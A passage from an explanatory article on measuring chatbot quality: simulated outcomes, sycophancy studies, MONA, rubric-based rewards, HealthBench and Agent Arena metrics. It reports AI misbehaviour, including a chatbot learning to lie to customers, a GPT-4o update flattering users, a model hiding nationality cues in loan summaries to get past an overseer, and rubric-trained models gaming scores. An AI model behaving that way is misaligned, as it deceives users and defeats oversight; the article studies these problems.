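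The participants spent none of their own money, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The problem was also unusually easy to fix in this shop, because the false claims contradicted a table available to the chatbot. Anyone with access to the table could have caught them without waiting for an outcome. Most advice about careers or relationships can't be checked that way.

### How good the simulator has to be

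Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and letting people follow bad advice to collect ratings would be unethical. RLHS therefore uses a language model to simulate what happens next. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes as long as they don't depend on what the chatbot said. For example, if the simulator isn't given the sales pitch, a false claim in it that a TV has 8K resolution can't affect the simulated outcome.

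They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate votes.

They also proved a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. If each later step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the measured difference between two conversations by at most

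$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, revealing 20 more steps shrinks this bound by 88%. But the bound covers only the part of the future that the judge doesn't see, not errors in the part that the simulator generates. A simulator that wrongly predicts that a diet supplement will work will reward a chatbot for recommending it, even if the chatbot describes it honestly. Liang and colleagues expect complex decisions with several stages to need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

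### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered ChatGPT's users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

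Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good. Its A/B tests, which track thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, suggested that the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' positive signals over the testers' unease.

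The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will block a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good.

OpenAI released a model that had received favourable votes and clicks, and soon regretted it. One reason these signals didn't reveal the problem may be that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to test it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the added flattery then raises its test score.

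It isn't clear how much the thumbs signal contributed, though, because each change had looked beneficial separately and OpenAI published no comparison with a version that left out only that signal. OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of the full release, partly from user feedback, so wider use and closer attention may have mattered more than a longer wait in revealing it.

### Do people prefer agreeable replies?

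*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as unjustified agreement or endorsement. By this definition, comforting a user after an argument isn't sycophantic, but assuring them without good reason that they were right is.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

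In the next experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not. After eight rounds, users of the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again.

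Nobody could check who had been at fault in these private conflicts, so some of the endorsement may have been deserved. In a second experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in conflicts where the Reddit community had blamed the author, and the effects on their judgment were two to three times as large. In this experiment, though, the alternative reply told them they were wrong, so part of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism.

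In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Participants were especially likely to say that the agreeable version understood them best, but they were no more likely to choose it than the other versions as the one that gave the most useful advice.

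However, more agreement doesn't always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with an "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two versions instructed to be sycophantic. When a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6%, and the more sycophantic of those two 8.7%.

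Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the objective version and 4.41 with the default. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the default, which already agreed with users' stated views at least 71.7% of the time on three benchmarks.

This fits the result from Ibrahim and colleagues, whose neutral version was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot because they had removed validating language from it. People may reward agreement up to about the level of default models, but not much beyond it.

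Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version may also have been less warm. In another study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the versions, and the final emails didn't detectably differ in quality. For an easy task like this, it may matter little whether the assistant is agreeable or more critical.

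### Weeks of use

A single conversation can't show whether approval lasts. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which people discussed personal problems with an assigned chatbot 12 times. Users of the agreeable version felt more understood and said they were more likely to act on its advice. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7).

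The time they spent with other people did not change relative to the neutral group, and their emotional well-being was no different. The drop in satisfaction was small and came from an exploratory measure. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical approval could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. They changed the model's internal activations to control how strongly it sought a personal relationship, for example by joking, confiding in the user or claiming to have feelings. Like agreeing with people, this trait can win votes without making a reply more useful.

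In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A vote on the first day would have exaggerated how much people liked these models a month later.

Participants' attachment didn't fade in the same way. Relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

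Other studies of well-being have mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks were no lonelier than people who played word games, and at two points they reported a stronger desire to connect with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a repeated survey of users, found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. A survey can't rule out that people who were already becoming isolated turned to chatbots. The randomised trials are better evidence about cause, but they lasted only a few weeks.

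### Asking users again later

People act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Developers could therefore learn a lot by asking users later how the advice worked out.

Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a comforting answer and may be true each time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from facing the situation, although no single reply looks bad enough to lose a pairwise comparison.

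They describe three kinds of training signal:

- Scores for features of a single reply, such as whether it invites the user to consider another person's perspective. These are cheap, but researchers would first have to show that the features predict later well-being.
- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- Comparisons between whole conversations based on users' later regret or clarity. These are the most direct and the most expensive.

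Anderson and colleagues concede that follow-up data can be sparse, biased and intrusive, and that a mode designed for people's own good can become paternalistic. They would let users choose the mode. They also consider immediate preferences a reasonable target for tasks like coding and summarising. They propose such a mode but don't test whether it would help anyone.

Later ratings can also miss harm that users haven't recognised. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Conversations with more potential for this received more thumbs-up than usual. In a very small number of cases, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, or acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Most of those who acted on conspiracy theories still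 believed them. A follow-up question would probably reveal the regret about the messages, but a user who still believes a false theory may give Claude a high rating.

### Retention

Companies already have one long-run measure, retention, the share of users who come back. It reflects what people do and requires no questionnaire. If people soon tire of empty flattery, retention will fall.

But people can also return for reasons that don't benefit them. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the chatbot that had made them less willing to apologise. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions increased people's intention to seek AI companionship without improving their well-being. A developer that chose between versions by retention could therefore end up favouring dependence. It could also penalise a chatbot that solves a problem in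 one conversation, since the user then has no need to come back. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that business targets reward continued use even when less use would be better for the user.

### The case for short-sighted training

Even an accurate long-run measure can be risky as a training target. Suppose developers train a chatbot on how satisfied its users are a month later. Good advice raises their satisfaction, but so does gradually lowering their expectations or persuading them that a bad result was someone else's fault. Training on the next vote does not reward tactics that take weeks to work.

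Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this argument at Google DeepMind. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), doesn't credit an action with the rewards that follow it, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. It replaces them with an overseer's judgment, so an action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ earns

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made before the outcome is known, of how much the action will help later. The model can still learn useful first steps, such as asking a clarifying question, if the overseer understands why they help. But it gets no credit for a plan that works in a way the overseer didn't foresee.

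In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The overseer scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs then passed. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it hadn't seen.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve them. In the data, nationality helped predict the right decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide clues to nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but MONA prevented this.

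The protection disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision and scored the summary by the result, and the hidden signals returned. They therefore see a danger in methods like RLHS, which also reward a model for simulated consequences. The outcome in the shop was a simple fact that left little to exploit, but a simulated career or marriage would leave much more.

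But MONA can't prevent sycophancy, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, because a flattering reply earns approval in a single step. The overseer's approval is also a prediction of later outcomes, so a model can still gain by making the overseer too optimistic. The chatbot in the shop learned to lie this way. MONA therefore needs an overseer who is harder to fool than a customer. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could consult prediction markets or commission research projects, since training doesn't require an instant answer.

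Because of this caution, a model trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseers fail to recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. They intended it for much more capable systems, whose mistakes people might not be able to detect.

Developers can also collect long-run feedback without training on it. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. Training that never includes the follow-up ratings doesn't reward a chatbot for influencing them. That safeguard weakens if the developer tests dozens of versions and always releases the one with the best follow-up ratings.

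## Scoring replies against rubrics

A rubric is an expert's list of what a reply to a particular prompt should and shouldn't do. A judge, usually an LLM, checks each reply against the list. This is pointwise scoring, because the judge scores one reply by itself. Rubrics let developers collect expertise in advance. For example, a paediatrician could spot that a chatbot's suggested drug dose is too high before anyone gives the drug, while a parent who follows the advice may learn of the error within hours of giving it.

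### From criteria to a score

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge sets $s_i$ to 1 if the criterion applies to the reply and to 0 if it doesn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual way to combine these marks:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

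A reply's score is its total points divided by the most points any reply could earn. Negative scores are clipped to 0.

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish four-year-old, and two replies earn these points:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases the dose on the child's weight | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains when to call a doctor | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 0 | 2 |
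| Sets out the doses in a list | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Opens with reassurance | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives a dose that is too high | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Total, out of 13 | | 9 | 3 |
| Score | | 0.69 | 0.23 |

A voter who misses the error would probably choose B, which is friendlier and easier to read. A scores higher here because B loses 10 points for the overdose and gains only 4 for its three advantages in style. With a penalty of 3 points, B would score 0.77 and win. The score shows how much better one reply is than the other only because a person decided how much each criterion counts.

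Dividing by the maximum gives every prompt the same top score, but it also makes each point worth less on rubrics with more positive points. The overdose lowers the score by 0.77 on this rubric but would lower it by only 0.20 on a rubric with 50 positive points, so a longer list of minor criteria can make a serious error look smaller. Whitfill and Slocum showed that choosing between models requires a unit that stays the same from prompt to prompt.

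### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, is probably the best-known benchmark of this kind. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the company built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Its 5,000 conversations came partly from language models and partly from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

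OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the replies. To check whether it marks as physicians would, OpenAI asked physicians to judge replies on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. On the same data, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports scores of 0.672 for physicians against one another and 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B.

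Agreeing with physicians as often as they agree with one another is not a very high standard, because they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians guessing at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases.

Differences in strictness between physicians caused few of these disagreements, accounting for only 2.4% of the variation in their marks. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and disagreed on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a prompt multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer prompts would help only a little, because these problems explained about 3% of the variation.

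Separate yes-or-no questions seem easier to mark consistently than overall quality. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a set of yes-or-no criteria for health advice with an overall score based on general principles. Agreement with six clinical experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.876 for the criteria and 0.291 for the overall score.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and o3 scored 59.8% on HealthBench in 2025. A harder successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists scores on the newer benchmark of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 outside it, 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, and 43.7 for replies written by physicians.

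The physicians had unlimited time and internet access. But Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it. About a third of the examples came from physicians looking for weaknesses in models, and the hardest conversations appeared 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would have. A short, sound reply may also lose points for leaving out things that a chatbot mentions by default. OpenAI still uses both benchmarks to track its models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, as similar to the company's best models on a combination of health tests.

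### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

A rubric score can also replace a reward model's score in training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Guided by a reference answer, OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each essential (worth 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

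A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The training algorithm, GRPO, makes a reply more likely if it scores above the average for its group. In one version, the judge marked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better.

The single-score version did up to 31% better on HealthBench than training on a 1-to-10 score without a rubric, and up to 7% better on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA result is useful evidence because that test has no rubric, so the model couldn't have gained just by learning to satisfy one. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, shows where the improvement came from:

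| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall score only | 23.9% |
| Overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric produced about two thirds of the total gain. Gunjal and colleagues also didn't compare rubrics with a reward model trained on pairwise votes, so their results don't show that rubrics are a better reward than votes.

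*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses checklist scores to build preference pairs for DPO. For each of 130,000 real user requests, a large Qwen model read several replies of varying quality, listed the ways a reply could fail, and turned the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model then scored two new replies on each question, with help from small programs for tasks like counting keywords. The reply with the higher weighted average became the "chosen" one. The researchers kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question.

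The checklist method improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five benchmarks tested, including a 3-point rise in its win rate on Arena-Hard. On InFoBench, which tests whether a model meets detailed requirements, checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, while training with two leading reward models raised it to 82.0 and 83.5. On IFEval, a test of formatting instructions, checklists raised the score from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it to 76.0. One reward model, however, beat checklists by a large margin on AlpacaEval, which uses more general requests. Checklists seem best suited to requests with many explicit requirements.

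Neither method makes full use of the size of a rubric score. The checklist method uses it to pick pairs, but DPO then trains only on which reply won. GRPO usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. In a group of two, scores of 0.72 and 0.70 become +1 and −1, and so do the scores of replies A and B from the paracetamol example, 0.69 and 0.23. The relative sizes of the gaps between replies to the same prompt still count, but a prompt where the replies differ only in tidiness can affect training as much as one where a reply could lead to an overdose.

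### How models exploit rubrics

In early experiments with checklists, some models wrote an overview of the reply instead of the reply. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist that required the reply to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material. Later studies found that longer training on rubrics can cause more serious problems.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics. Its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria specific to each conversation, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' shared criteria, which the training hadn't used. These include whether a reply makes an emergency referral clear. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. An LLM graded the replies,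 so the figures don't measure harm to patients.

The researchers attribute the problem to adding up points across rubric items. A model can make up for misjudging whether a child needs urgent care, which is hard to decide, by including several easy items, such as a reminder to drink water. They tested this on 300 replies from the untrained model. Naming one more relevant item, without explaining it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

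Their remedy is to group the criteria and award a group's points only if a reply satisfies every criterion in it. In the paracetamol example, suppose the two medical criteria and the overdose penalty form one group and the three style criteria form another. Even with the overdose penalty at 3 points, the medical group is worth 12 points and the style group 4. Reply A earns 12 of 16, or 0.75, and B earns 4, or 0.25, so B's friendly style no longer makes up for the overdose.

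Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while cutting the replies' length by 42% recovered almost none. The full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. The untrained model scored higher, at 54.1, but covered fewer of the criteria specific to each case.

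The harm depended on the subject. For writing tasks, two LLM judges that saw no rubric preferred the rubric-trained model almost every time.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They checked the judge's marks against a panel of three stronger models. With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. A typical mistake was accepting a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

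A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's replies were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The study doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline, but the imbalance would explain why the model kept adding unchecked claims.

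*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern over time. An independent measure of quality rose and then fell, while the rubric score kept rising. On one set of research questions, the measure fell 22 points from its peak. The researchers randomly left out some criteria during training so that a fixed template would be less likely to keep earning points.

Rubrics can also supplement votes. In October 2026, Arena announced a training method for image models that combines rubric rewards with preferences learned from 5 million pairwise votes. The method raised FLUX.2-dev, an existing image model, to second place on Arena's text-to-image leaderboard. Because that leaderboard is based on votes, the result shows that a model trained partly on rubrics can still please voters, but not whether its images met the written criteria better.

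### Correcting a cheap judge

A score is calibrated if it means the same thing across prompts and graders and matches what experts would decide. Rubric scores often aren't calibrated. When *MeditronFO* regraded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench with a different grader, the model scored 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had reported on the shared criteria but higher on the full benchmark, so no single adjustment could correct both results.

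Calibrating rubric scores requires some labels from the people whose judgment the scores are meant to predict. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other, but not with people.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, describes how a small number of such labels can correct a cheap judge's estimate of a win rate:

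1. The cheap judge scores both models' replies to every prompt. Subtracting model B's score from model A's gives a margin, $z$.
2. Experts decide which reply is better on a small sample of prompts, with a tie counting as half a win.
3. The sample is used to estimate how often experts prefer A's reply at each margin, for instance with

$$m(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

4. The average of $m(z)$ over all the prompts is the estimated win rate.

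Suppose the judge scores A higher by 0.1 on 600 prompts and B higher by 0.3 on the other 400. Counting wins gives A a win rate of 60%. With $\beta$ at 4.26, the value Sood estimated from a public dataset, experts would prefer the higher-scoring reply 60% of the time when the margin is 0.1 and 78% of the time when it is 0.3. A's corrected win rate is then about $0.6 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.22$, or 45%, which puts B ahead.

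The correction holds only if new prompts resemble the labelled ones. If the judge favours long replies and a new model writes much longer ones, the relationship between margins and expert choices may no longer apply. The error margin also has to include the uncertainty from the small sample.

Sood argues for estimating win rates when the sizes of a judge's scores are unreliable. In his data, the cheap judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of replies, and its scores correlated at only 0.39 with those of GPT-5, which stood in for an expert. When the judge scored two replies differently, it ranked them in the same order as GPT-5 did in 73.6% of cases.

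These figures don't show that the judge is better at comparing than at scoring. Counting its many ties as half right lowers the 73.6% to 64.1%, which is about what a correlation of 0.39 would produce. Sood also compared replies to the same prompt, and the judge was right in 22 of the 26 cases without a tie. But 18 of those 26 involved a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge was right in four of the other eight.

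The argument for win rates doesn't depend on this dataset, though. If a judge's scores bunch together or shift over time, using a win rate avoids treating small score differences as precise measurements. Sood agrees that setting a safety threshold or weighing benefits against drawbacks requires scores whose size is meaningful, so a win rate isn't enough for either.

### One reply at a time or two side by side

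Experiments comparing pairwise choice with separate scoring have reached different conclusions, partly because they tested different things. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested how easily a change of style sways an LLM judge. They took pairs of replies, found which one the judge preferred, and rewrote the other to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it chose between the replies, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately.

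A judge could resist such changes by giving almost everything the same score. The researchers partly addressed this with replies that broke one, two or three formatting instructions. When they made the worse reply more assertive, judges that scored replies separately stayed about as accurate, while judges that compared them directly became much less accurate, especially when the reply broke only one or two instructions. When both replies followed every instruction, separate scoring gave a tie 85% to 93% of the time and direct comparison only 2% to 7%, though it also allowed ties. The study used four open models that newer ones have surpassed, and its clearest test of accuracy covered only formatting instructions.

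In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges scored replies more accurately when they saw two together. The dataset contains 6,423 pairs of replies in 47 language varieties. Native speakers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone. LLM judges either scored one reply at a time or saw both and scored each. Seeing both raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying the better reply, or a tie, from 41.7% to 59.2%, and all eight judges improved by at least 10 percentage points. The individual scores also matched the native speakers' ratings better.

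A rubric improved judges' scores by an average of 4.3 points when they saw only one reply and by about 1 point when they saw both replies. A second reply and a rubric may both help a judge decide what counts as a 3 or a 4.

The human raters in *MENLO* had also seen both replies at once, so judges that saw both had an advantage in matching the human ratings. Whitehouse and colleagues didn't try to mislead the judges with changes of style, and their judges scored both replies instead of just choosing a winner. Tripathi and colleagues didn't test side-by-side scoring, so it isn't clear whether it would resist distractions as well as separate scoring did.

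The choice of format affects people too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for the same replies. The two disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons and 59.4% of about 42,000 by GPT-3.5. Disagreements include cases where one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Choosing at random among the three possible results would produce disagreement about 67% of the time. Replies in the inconsistent pairs tended to be closer in quality. In some cases people rated the denser reply higher but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two directly, so pairwise comparison isn't always the more superficial method.

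Bansal and colleagues also trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, then had each pick the best of several replies. When people compared the selected replies with a reference model's, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When people rated the replies instead, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, respectively. Testing a model with the same kind of feedback used to train it can therefore make that feedback look better than it is.

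### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric for a wedding toast might require the couple's names, a story about them and a length of under two minutes. A toast could meet every criterion and still be dull, which a voter would notice. Experts can add a criterion for humour, but the judge then has to decide what is funny, which brings back much of the subjectivity that the rubric was meant to remove.

Errors are even harder to list in advance, because a reply can be wrong in so many ways. Broad penalties help, such as penalties for unsupported additions. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two clinical benchmarks in which these penalties accounted for most of the difference between the leading models.

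Experts who agree on every criterion can still disagree about the weights. If one paediatrician deducts 10 points for the overdose and another deducts 3, they will rank the two paracetamol replies differently under the usual formula. Asking raters how much they would pay for a better reply can provide weights from more people, but someone still has to decide whose values count. The right criteria can also vary by country. *ClinConsensus* covers Chinese clinical practice because HealthBench doesn't include guidelines specific to China.

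Experts are expensive, and many projects can't recruit 262 physicians. *EvidenceAgentBench* reported results from rubrics that its author had drafted and physicians had not yet finished reviewing. Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models can do much of the rubric writing, but the rubrics worked best when the models had a good reference answer, which an expert may also have to write. Developers can avoid some of this cost where a program can test the finished work, as with much computer code.

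## Measuring whether the user's task was done

A program can often test code that a chat model writes, but when the model writes a sales report or plans a trip, a developer has to work out from the user's behaviour whether the result was useful. Arena, the site best known for pairwise votes, now evaluates agents this way. Agents are language models that carry out a job in many steps with tools such as web search and a command line. The Agent Arena ranking, which opened on 4 June 2026, doesn't use pairwise votes because each vote would require a user to supervise two agents doing the same job, sometimes for hours.

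Each user works with one agent instead, and Arena records what happens. In one week Arena counted 160,480 tasks, and the largest category was writing code, at 17.5%. Most users handed over a whole job rather than asking for advice. Users downloaded files from their sessions more than 50,000 times.

### Assigning models at random

If users chose their own models, they might save the hardest jobs for the best one, which could then fail more often than a weaker model doing easy work. Agent Arena therefore picks the model at random for each session, so every model gets a similar mix of users and jobs. For each measure of success $Y$, Arena estimates the effect of model $m$, usually against an even mix of all $M$ models:

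$$\tau_m = \mathbb{E}[Y(m)] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'} \mathbb{E}[Y(m')]$$

Here $Y(m)$ is the result a session would have with model $m$. The effect is the model's average result minus the average for all models. Arena then averages the effects for the separate measures and calls the resulting figure "net improvement".

Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The average is 60%, so the best model's effect, meaning its lead over the average, is +10 points. If a fourth model joins and completes 20%, the average falls to 50% and the best model's effect doubles, even though the model hasn't improved. The order of the models doesn't change, but figures from different months aren't comparable. Arena (2026) put Claude Opus 5 first on 13 August at +12.19%, which was its lead over the average of that day's 49 models.

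The same method could measure the effect of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, but so far Agent Arena ranks only the models. In a separate test of 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses, Arena found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar.

### What counts as success

The June ranking used five signals:

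| Signal | What counted in the agent's favour | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task was "approve" | User |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contained more praise than complaint | User |
| Steerability | The user accepted the fix after correcting the agent | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent soon ran a working command after a failed one | Computer |
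| Tool hallucination | The agent never called a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Confirmed success, praise and steerability are still opinions. They come from people who have worked with the result for a while, so they are probably better informed than votes on a first reply. But a user can approve a spreadsheet with a wrong formula. If the five signals carry equal weight, opinions make up three fifths of the score.

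The signals also lose information. For example, under the June definition, a user who wrote "looks great" twice and complained once that the agent had deleted a folder counted as a success.

Random assignment doesn't correct for users who give no feedback. Suppose two models each satisfy 60 out of 100 users, and all the satisfied users click "approve". The first model's 40 disappointed users all click "disapprove", but half of the second model's leave without rating. If Arena counts only rated tasks, the first model's measured success rate is 60% and the second's is 75%.

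Two of the original signals had a related flaw, because an agent could earn credit only after making a mistake. Suppose one agent makes 2 mistakes and fixes 1 after the user's correction, while another makes 30 and fixes 24. The second agent would have scored higher on steerability, 80% to 50%, although it left 6 mistakes unfixed and the first left 1. On 30 September Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so agents now get credit for being right the first time.

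On 12 October, Arena replaced its bash recovery metric with the share of commands that fail. The old rules sometimes flagged a correct test or an empty search as a failure, so an LLM judge now decides whether the agent was at fault. Arena says this is more accurate, but it replaces simple rules with a model's judgment.

Arena revised the ranking again on 18 November. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, lists the signals as task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and bash reliability. It no longer includes tool hallucination, the easiest of the original signals to check mechanically. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but is second on task completion, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its overall lead must come from the other three signals.

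Another way to check finished work is to use it. In November 2026 Arena described a method in which computer-using agents try out applications built by a model. A model trained only on the results of these tests gained 50 Arena points, which on the usual scale means winning about 57% of votes against its earlier version. Voters seem to notice whether an application works, at least when they can click through it themselves.

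### What a task costs

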